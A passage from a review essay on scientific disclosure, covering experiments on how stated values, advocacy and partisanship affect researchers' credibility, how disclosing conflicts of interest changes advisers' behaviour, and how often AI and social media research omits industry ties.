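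The 314 participants in the first study trusted the gay Lohr slightly more on average, by 4.92 to 4.66 on a six-point scale, but most of them had very favourable attitudes towards LGBTQ people. In the second study, whose 307 participants had more varied attitudes, being vegan made no difference to trust in Lohr on average. By the study's regression estimates, however, people with clearly favourable attitudes to veganism trusted the vegan Lohr about 0.4 points more than the non-vegan one, and people with less favourable attitudes trusted the vegan about 0.3 points less. The typical attitude in this second group was only a little below the middle of the scale.

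Participants reacted this way before there were any results to like or dislike. After reading about a vegan researcher, people with unfavourable views of veganism also became more critical of the whole field, while people with favourable views became less critical of it.

When the team asked for opinions on Lohr's personal connection, 48% of respondents were negative and 17% were positive. The most common worry was bias. Yet the ratings showed no average penalty, so what people say about disclosure in general doesn't reliably predict how they treat a particular researcher.

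The design can't show whether Lohr should have disclosed nothing, because both versions disclosed something, and "I am not a vegan" may reassure a sceptic more than silence would. Saying that one is vegan is also not quite a statement of values, although most readers would guess some of Lohr's values from it.

### Advocating a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues tested what happens when a scientist goes beyond saying that he cares about the climate and says what should be done about it. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans read about a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, described as either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist. Each participant then saw one of six Facebook posts by Wilson. In the mildest, he reported recent evidence about climate change. In others,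 he discussed the pros and cons of several policies, called for action in general, or backed a specific measure.

One of the researchers describes the results in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation. Wilson was about as credible when he called for limits on carbon emissions from coal power plants as when he reported evidence. He lost credibility only when he argued for building more nuclear plants. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything.

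According to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, the team's explanation is that people respond more to the issue than to the act of advocating. That would also fit the BPA results, where the finding and the particular value both mattered. But Wilson's posts were mild. Participants rated all of them as more scientific than political, and they saw only his promotion of an interview, not the interview itself. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), warned scientists not to treat the study as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

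Protest can damage a researcher's credibility more than stating values alone. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, showed 491 Americans two environmental scientists. One gave interviews and public lectures "as a neutral expert". The other combined a very frank disclosure of her values with activism: she described her research as "closely aligned to my personal passions and my politics", attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the neutral expert's at 5.65. They also thought the activist slightly more hypocritical, but considered her just as moral and agreed with her about as much.

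In a second study with 636 people, the activist had recently been arrested for blocking trains, and the other scientist taught classes and organised lectures. This time participants rated the activist's findings less credible, at 6.71 out of 10 compared with 8.15 for the other scientist's. Trust in the whole field also fell, though by less. People who already had little trust in science reacted more strongly.

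Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, seem to contradict this. They gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In different versions, a scientist joined the protest, only endorsed it, or wasn't mentioned. They found very strong evidence that trust in environmental scientists in general was the same across all three versions. They could compare trust in the scientist himself only between the versions where he joined and endorsed the protest, and found weak evidence of no difference. But endorsing the protest may already have caused most of the loss of trust in him. Thürmer and colleagues compared their activist with a scientist who stayed away from protest altogether, which is closer to the choice a researcher faces.

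### Signalling a party

Readers react much more strongly to party politics. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,704 Americans to rate five invented academics, each with a Twitter biography and a real tweet that suggested a political leaning. Participants found a moderate Democrat 7% less credible than a neutral academic, and a moderate Republican 9% less credible. They found a strong Democrat 11% less credible and a strong Republican 39% less credible.

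| Academic's apparent politics | Credibility among Democrats, compared with a neutral academic | Credibility among Republicans, compared with a neutral academic |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Democrat | about the same | −16% |
| Strong Democrat | about the same | −26% |
| Moderate Republican | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −60% | −12% |

Each participant rated all five academics, so they could easily notice the differences in politics, much as Kesselheim's doctors could notice the different funders. Strongly partisan tweets may also be ruder or less accurate than neutral ones, and some participants may have reacted to that. But a second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results, and 135 journalists also rated Republican academics much lower than neutral ones.

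Another experiment was designed to separate the effect of a scientist's research topic from the effect of the scientist's party. All the profiles were of economists. Some shared research on a politically charged topic, and some also signalled a political side. Democrats found economists more credible when they shared research that suited Democratic views, while Republicans found the same economists less credible. A party signal strengthened or weakened these reactions, depending on whether it matched the reader's own party. An academic can therefore lose credibility with some readers because of what she chooses to study, even if she states no values and makes no recommendations.

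Alabrese and colleagues also asked 128 scientists to predict the penalty for political posts, and the scientists expected a larger one than the public imposed. Researchers who keep their values out of their papers for fear of the reaction may also be overestimating it, particularly if they imagine the reaction to a partisan tweet.

### Admitting a mistake

Some awkward admissions increase trust. Adam Fetterman's team at the University of Houston gave 500 people an invented article about a scientist whose finding had failed to replicate. Depending on the version, the scientist admitted being wrong, insisted that the effect was real, or declined to comment. Fickman reports in *Common*, a university press release, that people rated the scientist who admitted the mistake higher for expertise, integrity and benevolence. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021)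 found in two studies, with 702 people in all, that researchers gained trust when they criticised their own work and planned to improve it, although in the second study this was largely because people disliked the researcher who offered no self-criticism. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues found that people trust scientists more when a description makes them sound intellectually humble.

Fetterman's study does not show that readers reward honesty in general, so it is weak support for asking researchers to disclose their values. Readers in the study already knew about the scientist's failed replication, and the alternatives to admitting it looked stubborn or evasive. Readers of an ordinary paper usually have no such evidence against the author, and a value statement may be the first they hear of a possible bias. Admitting a mistake also corrects it, whereas a researcher who states her values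 still holds them.

The comparison suggests that disclosure will look better when readers already suspect something. A researcher whose concern about extinction is well known reveals little by mentioning it in a paper, and she may look evasive if she leaves it out.

### Readers who disagree about AI

Plastics, veganism and climate change are very different topics from AI safety, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over. Readers' tendency to forgive a conclusion that goes against the author's values probably will, and up to a point it is sensible. Suppose half of all models are unsafe, and an evaluator who cares mainly about preventing extinction has a low threshold for flagging them. She flags 98% of unsafe models and 25% of safe ones, compared with 95% and 10% for the evaluator without shares in the earlier example.

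| | Evaluator without shares | Evaluator who fears extinction most |
|---|---|---|
| Chance a model is unsafe after she calls it unsafe | 90% | 80% |
| Chance a model is unsafe after she calls it safe | 5% | 3% |

A reader who learns of the evaluator's priorities should believe her alarms a little less and her reassurances a little more. Participants in Elliott and colleagues' study tended to rate Spence lower when his conclusion matched his values, but they didn't rate him significantly higher when it didn't. If readers of AI research do the same, the evaluator will lose credibility when she raises an alarm and gain too little when she calls a model safe. However, the participants were rating Spence, not the risks of BPA, so they may have updated their beliefs about BPA more sensibly than their opinion of him.

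The vegan study may be the best guide to how an already divided audience would react. If AI safety readers behave like its participants, a researcher who writes "I give great weight to preventing extinction" will gain trust from people who share her concern and lose it among people who think the subject is science fiction. Average trust could stay the same while the two groups move further apart. This would be a poor result even for someone who cares only about persuasion, because the people she most needs to convince would trust her less. Some of them might also think less of the field, as some participants did after reading about one vegan researcher, and AI safety is small enough for this to matter to her colleagues.

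Regulation is more like the case Kotcher tested. He found that a scientist could call for action in general with little loss of credibility, but lost more by recommending an unpopular measure, nuclear power. An AI researcher might similarly keep readers' trust when asking for more safety testing and lose it by recommending a pause in development. But people disagree about AI policy in ways that don't always follow party lines, so it is hard to predict which proposals would have this effect.

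Values, policies and sides are also hard to separate in this field. Concern for future generations is a value, and support for a licensing law is a policy position. "Effective altruist" and "accelerationist" (someone who wants AI development to go faster) are closer to party labels. Readers who know the field may infer a label when the author has stated only a value. If the experiment with economists is any guide, they may infer it as soon as they see that the paper is about extinction. The large penalties in the Twitter study are therefore relevant even to AI researchers who have never mentioned a political party, though nobody knows how large the penalties would be for them.

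It is also harder to isolate the effect of stated values when a researcher works for an AI company. An Anthropic employee who writes that she believes in the company's mission states a value, but she also reminds readers that she works there and may own shares. A reader who then trusts her less could be reacting to her belief, her finances or his own dislike of Anthropic. In the BPA experiments, Spence had no such employer, and the experimenters could change his values without changing anything else about him.

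All these experiments compare invented people, so participants knew only what the experimenters had written. Real researchers post online, sign open letters and have colleagues who talk about them. Alabrese and colleagues found that 44% of the 97,737 American academics they studied on Twitter had taken a side on at least one of five political issues. Readers also have their own suspicions. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports survey results in which 84% of American adults were at least somewhat confident that scientists provide trustworthy information about their own area. But 70% thought that when a study goes against the interests of the organisation running it, scientists are more likely to withhold the finding than to publish it.

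Readers may therefore treat an AI researcher who leaves her values out of a paper differently from the Spence who stated none. They may guess her values wrongly, or learn them later from a critic who says she hid them. None of these experiments measured how much trust she would lose in either case.

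## Does disclosure change what advisers and researchers do?

The experiments on readers kept an author's words the same and changed only what readers knew about her. But a real author usually knows before she writes that she will have to disclose her interests, and this may affect what she writes or which interests she accepts. In laboratory experiments, paid advisers often exaggerate more when they disclose a conflict of interest they can't avoid, but many refuse the conflict if they have the choice. There is much less evidence about researchers.

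### The coin-jar experiment

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess how much money was in six jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Of the 147 students, 80 were estimators, who made the guesses, and 67 were advisers. In each round, the advisers examined a jar closely and wrote a suggested value. They knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator, who then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away.

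Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value and less for worse guesses, down to nothing if they were more than $5 out. The advisers' pay depended on which of three conditions they were in:

1. Some advisers earned more when their estimator guessed accurately, and a note under the suggestion said so.
2. Some earned more when their estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. The estimators didn't know this.
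3. Some had the same incentive to push guesses up, and a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed it.

Advisers also wrote down their own best estimate in private and earned a bonus if it was accurate. This let the experimenters compare what advisers believed with what they told people.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, no disclosure | Adviser paid for high guesses, with disclosure |
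|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure had two opposite effects on the guesses. Advisers inflated their suggestions more, and estimators took more off them. The averages show which effect was larger:

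extra bias in the advice = 24.16 − 20.16 = $4.00

extra discount = (24.16 − 18.14) − (20.16 − 16.81) = $2.67

net effect on guesses = 4.00 − 2.67 = $1.33

Estimators corrected for about two-thirds of the bias that disclosure added, so their guesses were still $1.33 higher than if they had not been told about the conflict. The increase in the advisers' bias was statistically significant, but the net rise in estimators' guesses could have been due to chance.

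The average guess is also a poor measure of the harm. With disclosure, it came within two cents of the jars' true average of $18.16, because students tended to underestimate the coins and the advisers' exaggeration happened to offset this. But individual estimators missed by $1.55 more on average after a disclosure, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and earned 34 cents less per round. The experimenter announced the true value of each jar in the last three rounds, but there was no sign that this helped them.

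### Exaggeration or licence

Cain and his colleagues offered two possible explanations for the worse advice. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset how much they expected estimators to discount their advice. They may also have felt that biased advice was more acceptable because the estimators had received a warning, an effect called moral licensing.

Strategic exaggeration could account for part of the $4 that advisers added to their suggestions under disclosure. Estimators guessed about 83% of the suggested value without disclosure and about 75% with it. To keep the average guess at $16.81 despite the larger discount, advisers would have had to suggest $22.39, which is $2.23 more than without disclosure. They went $1.77 beyond that, perhaps because they felt entitled to or because they expected a larger discount than they got.

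Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms, strategic exaggeration and licensing. In one study, as Cain and Banker describe it, advisers knew a range that contained the number of jelly beans in a jar, and they rated how ethical it would be to give a number outside that range. Asking about ethics can help to separate licensing from strategic exaggeration, because an adviser can exaggerate strategically without changing her mind about what is right.

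The two explanations lead to different predictions about research. The peer reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* ignored authors' disclosures, and an author who expects this has no strategic reason to exaggerate. But she could still feel that she had done her duty by declaring her shares, and then describe her results less carefully.

### Houses, dots and reputations

Because students were bad at valuing coins, Cain and his colleagues ran another experiment with 261 people, who served either as estimators guessing the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses or as their advisers. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest copied out the disclosure by hand. Disclosure raised advisers' average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000, although advisers in both groups privately thought the houses were worth about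 $204,000. Estimators' average guess rose by about $8,400, which again could be chance. But their pay fell by more than a third, from $1.37 to 87 cents per house, a statistically significant drop.

When Sunita Sah repeated the house-price study in 2019, advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict, but she found little or no effect on the accuracy of the people they advised. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms clients.

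Sah and Loewenstein (2014), *Nothing to Declare*, found a larger effect in an experiment with 97 advisers. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled in. Each adviser's partner saw only nine dots and had to guess how many were filled in on the whole grid. Advisers earned money if the guess was too high, and more if it was at least 100 too high. They overstated the number by an average of 29 when their partners didn't know about these payments, and by 92 when they did. Partners trusted the advice less when the payments were disclosed, but they still guessed even higher than advised, by an average of 100 too many.

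All these advisers had little to lose by exaggerating, but a researcher might stay honest to protect her reputation. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) tested this by having clients choose between two jars of coins based on what an adviser told them. The adviser earned 75 cents whenever a client picked her and another 50 cents if the client then chose jar A. Clients rated their advisers from one to five stars, and later clients saw the average rating before picking one.

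When clients didn't know about the bonus for jar A, Deck and Tracy found little evidence of bias, so the wish for good ratings may have been enough to restrain advisers. Advisers whose clients did know favoured jar A, in a way that clients found hard to detect. This is worrying for anyone who relies on reputation to keep disclosed conflicts harmless. But each group had only 18 advisers, and they never learned their own ratings, whereas researchers usually find out when their colleagues stop trusting them.

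### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

In the experiments described so far, advisers had no say in how they were paid. Many researchers can avoid a conflict of interest by turning down a consulting contract or selling their shares. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah had pointed out that disclosure should, in theory, give people a reason to avoid such conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein tested this in two further experiments.

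In the first of these, advisers could choose to earn $5 if their partner guessed accurately or $10 if the partner guessed at least 100 dots too high. Of the advisers whose choice would stay secret, 63% took the conflicted $10 deal, compared with 33% of those who had to disclose their choice. Disclosure also made the advice much more accurate on average and raised the share of partners who guessed correctly from 14% to 35%.

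| | Choice stays secret | Choice must be disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average overstatement by those who accepted | 99 dots | 52 dots |
| Average overstatement by those who refused | −1 dot | −14 dots |
| Average overstatement by all advisers | 62 dots | 8 dots |

Just over half of the improvement came from more advisers refusing the conflict. If only the proportions who accepted and refused had changed, and each group had given the same advice as under secrecy, the average overstatement would have fallen from 62 dots to about 32. The rest of the fall came from lower suggestions within each group. Among advisers who accepted the conflict, that difference could be chance, but there was no sign that disclosure made their advice worse. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that disclosure may make people feel entitled to give biased advice when they cannot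 avoid a conflict, but not when they have chosen it.

Advisers gave up money by refusing the conflict, earning $1.79 on average compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. About three-quarters of those who refused gave an ethical reason. The stakes were tiny, however. An AI researcher who gives up equity may lose a far larger sum, and the satisfaction of acting ethically might not make up for it.

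In the last experiment, 248 university alumni acted as advisers. Without disclosure, 39% accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 16% under mandatory disclosure and 23% under voluntary disclosure. The difference between the mandatory and voluntary results could be due to chance. Voluntary disclosure probably worked because the experimenters told partners whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. Readers of a research paper are much less likely to notice that a disclosure statement is missing.

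Whether a disclosure rule reduces bias overall may therefore depend on how many people can avoid their conflicts. In the dots experiments, disclosure added about 63 dots of bias for advisers who were stuck with a conflict and removed about 54 for those who had a choice. If p is the share of advisers who have a choice, the average bias falls when

54p > 63(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 54%. The two experiments paid advisers differently, so nobody should apply this figure to a real profession. But it suggests that the same rule could improve the conduct of outside consultants and worsen that of employees.

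People can also keep a conflict of interest and avoid having to disclose it. Cain warns in his dissertation that they may arrange their affairs so that a disclosure rule doesn't technically apply, even if this leaves them worse off. For instance, if a form covers only payments, a developer could offer a researcher free use of its models instead.

### Norms, penalties and obvious lies

In Deck and Tracy's simple model of an adviser's choice, the value of an act to her is the sum of its moral and financial value. Suppose misleading a client would earn her $10, but her conscience counts it as a loss of $12. She stays honest. If disclosure makes her feel watched, the moral loss might rise to $15, which gives her even more reason to be honest. But if she also thinks that a client who has been warned should look after himself, that loss might halve to $7.50, and she will mislead him. The model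 doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that the effect of disclosure on advice depends on what advisers think their role requires, because disclosure reminds them of that norm. When ordinary participants played financial advisers, a role in which they considered self-interest normal, disclosure tended to make their advice more biased, but it tended to make their advice less biased when they played medical advisers, who are supposed to put patients first. Disclosure also typically reduced bias among real financial and medical professionals, whose training often emphasises the client's interests.

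Penalties can restrain advisers too. In an experiment by Bryan Church and Xi Kuang, disclosure reduced advisers' bias when investors could penalise them for bad advice. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found a similar benefit when clients received feedback and advisers could build reputations.

Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically obvious. Church and Kuang's advisers knew that numbers outside a certain range were wrong, and the system automatically penalized anyone who gave one if the investor had asked for this. In some of Sah's designs, medical advisers knew that another option was clearly better for the patient, while financial advisers could plausibly believe in their own recommendation. The medical advisers might have been more honest only because they had no excuse for bad advice. When Sah removed that excuse in both settings, Cain and Banker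 say, her results showed only that disclosure reduces deliberate lying when medical norms apply. Doctors who take money from a drug company usually believe that the drug works, so this finding may not apply to them.

This objection is a good one against relying on penalties, but it is less complete against Sah's work, since a norm that discourages lies might also make a professional check her honest judgments more carefully. Disclosure also doesn't work just because the lying is deliberate, since the advisers in the first dots experiment knew the exact answer and still lied more after disclosing. Unlike Church and Kuang's advisers, they were safe from being caught.

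Cain helped design the coin-jar experiment, so he was defending his own findings. The article states that its authors had no conflicts of interest. That is correct on Bero and Grundy's view, which does not count attachment to one's earlier work as a conflict of interest. But a reader judging a dispute between rival experiments would want to know about that attachment.

In AI safety, penalties would work best on the parts of an evaluation that others can check. If a developer reports 3 harmful answers out of 1,640 and an outside team can rerun the prompts, making up that count would be risky. Choosing prompts unlikely to draw harmful answers would be much safer for the developer, who could always say that the prompts seemed realistic.

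### The record of moral licensing

The idea of moral licensing became popular in psychology after a 2001 paper by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller. In their experiments, people were more likely to favour a man or a white person after they had had a chance to show they weren't prejudiced, for example by rejecting sexist statements or choosing a Black job applicant. Other psychologists reported similar effects in studies of cheating, charity and green shopping.

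In 2015 Irene Blanken and her co-authors combined 91 such studies and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But the studies had about 81 participants each. With 81 people split into two groups, a true effect of 0.31 would reach statistical significance only a little over a quarter of the time, and only if the measured effect was about 0.44 or more. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects will be too large even when there is a real effect.

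*Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrects for that bias in two ways. The first method uses the way effects shrink as studies become more precise to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave an effect of −0.05, or no licensing. The second estimates how often non-significant results go missing, and it gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

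Direct replications have mostly been disappointing. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, give Monin and Miller's original effect size as 0.87, but a replication across many laboratories with more than 3,000 people found only 0.15. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated another of Monin and Miller's experiments with 932 people. They found almost no effect when participants chose between ethnic groups and a clear effect in the opposite direction when they chose between men and women.

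The broadest test of moral licensing is *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), which drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with 2.5 times as many participants. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed the reverse, with people who had behaved well continuing to do so, and 72% showed neither. Don Moore, who helped run the coin-jar experiment and had used licensing to explain his own results, also co-wrote this paper, which provides some of the strongest evidence against the theory.

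Two newer analyses suggest that licensing may still occur when the second act is something bad, a category that includes biased advice. Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 effects and found reliable licensing only in studies where the second act was a bad one, such as cheating, rather than a failure to do something good. The average effect in those studies was 0.25. Donnelly and colleagues' replications also found licensing only for dishonest or immoral acts, and one of those effects was marginal.

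*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) estimated, after correcting for publication bias, a licensing effect of 0.51 when participants knew that others would see their responses and about zero when they were unobserved. Perhaps moral licensing depends on earning a good reputation, which requires an audience. This would explain why online replications fail, and it would make licensing more likely after published disclosures, which are meant for an audience. But the observed group contained only 11 effects and 546 people, and plausible values for its average effect ranged from 0 to 0.79.

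The weak record of moral licensing doesn't undo the coin-jar result, because several experiments have found that advisers give worse advice after disclosing, whatever the reason. Cain and his co-authors' explanation also differs from the usual licensing theory, in which doing a good deed makes people feel entitled to do a bad one. In their explanation, an adviser thinks "they know I'm paid to push the number up, so it's fair play" and believes that responsibility has passed to the listener. The failed replications provide little evidence about whether people reason like that, and strategic exaggeration doesn't depend on morality at all.

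### Doctors and payment registers

Some of the best evidence on conduct outside the laboratory comes from American laws that made drug companies' payments to doctors public. Deck and Tracy summarise three studies. In Massachusetts, a disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A federal law had little effect on the average payment, but companies began to pay more money to fewer doctors. In a third study, which compared doctors in states that posted payments publicly, payments fell for those who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

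This pattern resembles the choices in the dots experiments. Doctors with small ties may have decided that a free lunch wasn't worth appearing on a public list, while those with large ties kept them. If so, a count of conflicts would overstate the law's success, because the largest conflicts are the most likely to affect a doctor's judgment.

The fall in prescriptions is harder to interpret because it included generic drugs as well as branded ones, and companies mostly pay doctors to promote brands. If doctors had only stopped favouring their sponsors, generic prescriptions might have risen as some patients switched from branded drugs. The fall in both suggests that doctors became more cautious about these drugs, which would help patients who didn't need them and harm those who did.

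None of these studies measured what researchers write. Medical journals have long asked authors for disclosures, but the 2017 Cochrane review still found that company-sponsored studies were more favourable to the product. Disclosure hasn't removed the difference, though it's unclear from the review whether the difference would have been larger or smaller without disclosure.

Trial registration is a different kind of disclosure, in which researchers publish their planned methods and outcomes before they start. It could restrain an author more directly than a statement of her financial interests, because anyone can compare the plan with the paper and see whether she changed the outcome she reports. A statement of interests shows only why she might have changed it.

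### From coin jars to safety evaluations

An AI safety evaluator resembles a coin-jar adviser in some important ways. She has seen far more of the model than her readers have, and she often has to choose a figure or verdict from a defensible range. If she leans towards the reassuring end, nobody can prove she did it deliberately, and she may not realise she has done so.

The two are otherwise very different. The students had no professional standards for valuing coins, and every extra dollar in a guess could raise their pay at once. An evaluator signs her work and may need the same readers to believe her next year. One paper will usually have little effect on the value of her shares. Some of her many readers may be able to test the model themselves, while the estimators had only a brief look at the jar.

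These differences make it unlikely that disclosure would inflate a safety verdict as much as it inflated the students' suggestions, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Concern for her reputation restrains an author only if readers eventually find out that she was wrong, and no alignment paper in Navaie's small sample had independent checks. In that respect, many evaluators are closer to Deck and Tracy's advisers, whose clients saw the true value of the jar they had picked but only a rough signal of the other jar's value.

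The effect of disclosure also depends on who employs the author. When she works for the company whose model she evaluates, the paper normally names the company. This already warns readers, so disclosing her shares may do little to change her sense of responsibility. She also can't avoid the main conflict without changing jobs. Disclosure could do more to change the sense of responsibility of an academic who is offered a consulting contract by a developer, because readers wouldn't otherwise know about the tie. It could also be more likely to lead her to avoid the conflict, because she can still refuse the contract.

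Experimenters could test fairly cheaply whether disclosure changes what evaluators do. They could give evaluators the same set of model answers to score, pay some of them more for reporting low harm rates, and vary whether that payment would be disclosed above the results. A third group could choose between the payment tied to harm rates and a flat fee. For the test to be realistic, the answers would need to be ambiguous enough that a biased score could pass as an honest opinion.

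### After a statement of values

None of these experiments had researchers state their values and then measured how they did their research. The closest work, *Moral Credentialing and the Rationalization of Misconduct* (Brown, Tamborski and colleagues, 2011), applied licensing theory to academic misconduct among students. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, participants cheated more after imagining giving to charity. Few licensing effects have replicated, so this is weak evidence even about students.

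The effect of disclosing a value may depend on which value it is. In experiments published in 2009, people who had endorsed Barack Obama for president were afterwards more willing to favour white people, but endorsing John Kerry, a white Democrat, had no such effect. The endorsement apparently had to make people feel they had shown they weren't prejudiced. By analogy, writing "I want AI to benefit everyone" might make an author feel freer to act on her biases than writing "I discount future years at 0.1%", because only the first makes her sound good.

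Disclosing their values could also lead researchers to exaggerate strategically. A researcher who writes that preventing extinction is her priority may inflate her estimate of the risk because she expects readers to discount it. Readers who ignored or shared her values would then overestimate the risk.

Disclosing her values could instead make an author more careful. Myrdal expected authors to be less biased once they had written down their premises, and Donnelly and colleagues found that good behaviour led more often to further good behaviour than to bad. An author who has disclosed that she fears extinction may expect critics to look for signs of that fear in her estimates, and so check them herself first.

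## What AI research discloses and what it leaves out

AI papers normally list their authors' employers, but readers learn about other ties, such as a grant from Google, shares in the company or a job there two years ago, only if the authors add a statement. Studies of technology research suggest that many authors leave such ties out.

### Employers on the title page

Bosten and Kleinberg measured the ties to companies that are visible in authors' affiliations. They downloaded papers published since 2000 from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, and sorted the affiliations by searching for company names and for terms such as "Ltd" and "University". They counted a paper as having a conflict of interest if at least one author listed a company.

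By this measure, 27.65% of the papers had a conflict. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. It was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's most prestigious conferences, and 18% at workshops. About nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had an academic one.

The measure is crude. It does not distinguish a Google engineer's paper on grammar from Google's evaluation of its own product, and it misses a professor who consults for Google but lists only her university as her affiliation.

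As of February 2025, according to Bosten and Kleinberg, the ACL's code of ethics didn't require authors to state their conflicts of interest, although the same researchers must do so when they publish in journals. They proposed adding a short statement or a checkbox at submission. A statement describing the conflict would be more useful, since a checkbox alone would add little to the authors' listed employers.

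In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a stricter rule requiring authors to declare their funding and competing interests, but only in the final version of a paper. Reviewers judge an anonymous draft without the declaration, so it can inform readers but can't affect which papers the conference accepts. The trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* suggests that most reviewers would have ignored the declaration even if they had seen it. No conference rule covers the safety reports that developers publish on their own websites.

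### Ties missing from social media papers

Finding the ties that authors omit requires looking outside the paper. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) took 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and searched public records for ties between the papers' 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. (Bak-Coleman is also the critic who questioned METR's independence.) A tie could be a job, funding, or a collaboration with company employees. It counted only if it fell within the period covered by the journal's policy, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

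| | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one author had a tie within the journal's period | 49% |
| The paper revealed a tie somewhere, including in the list of employers | 20% |
| The authors declared a competing interest | 13% |

In only about two in five of the papers with ties was a tie disclosed anywhere in the paper. Of the 227 papers with an explicit declaration of no competing interests, 42% had ties, compared with 49% of all the papers, so such a declaration is only weak evidence that a paper has no ties. The team found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time.

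Of the 80 academic editors, 34% also had at least one tie, as did about 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to let the journal name them. None of these ties appeared in the published papers, though reviewers may have told the editors privately. The team estimates that only about one paper in five had no tie among its authors, editor or reviewers, assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who were named.

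The true figures could be higher. When the team compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The search also couldn't detect shares, most consulting or unrestricted gifts. But the most common tie was a past collaboration, and a researcher who once wrote a paper with a Google employee may honestly not think of that as a competing interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that this explains the omissions, because papers with disclosed ties had a similar mix of jobs, grants and collaborations to those without.

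Three months before they published the count, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) had written in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that industry manipulation of research on information technologies was "already well underway". Outsiders can't easily check the count because the team is withholding the data to avoid identifying individuals. But the team's own disclosure is unusually full. It includes accommodation that Google and Meta paid for at two conferences, a paid talk at Amazon, and a $50,000 Meta grant from which the author concerned received no money.

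The 2025 paper explains why even complete disclosure might not reveal a company's influence. In what philosophers call industrial selection, a company looks for researchers whose usual methods already produce results it likes, and pays them to continue. No one changes a finding, but the published research is biased because the company affects which researchers have the money to publish. A reader who learns about the grant and checks the methods will find an honest researcher doing what she has always done.

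Company researchers can also influence results through technical choices that a statement of interests wouldn't mention. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers counted results as significant at a threshold of 0.1. When company researchers and academics later studied possible harm to the 2020 US election, they corrected for the number of tests they ran. In one of these studies, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump. The correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the result no longer counted as significant, although it would have passed the threshold in the well-being study. Each rule is defensible by itself, and a reader would have to compare the papers to notice the difference.

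These figures describe research on social media and don't measure rates for AI safety research. The team didn't sample safety papers or look for ties to OpenAI or Anthropic. The papers also came from journals with disclosure policies, while much AI safety research appears at conferences, as preprints or on company websites.

No comparable count of AI safety papers appears to exist, so their disclosure could be better or worse. Many AI safety researchers work for developers and name their employer, so readers can see their main tie to the industry. But no public database would show an employee's equity, an academic's free access to a model, or the AI company shares that fund a foundation's grant.

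### Company roles in a policy paper

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that five of the 17 had company roles that the article didn't mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The other four had co-founded companies, such as Databricks and World Labs, that AI regulation might affect.

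A note added to the article in October 2024 said that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and were giving only their personal views. Readers still couldn't tell which authors or companies were involved. The note is accurate, but it makes all 17 authors look slightly suspect, including the 12 whose affiliations nobody had questioned.

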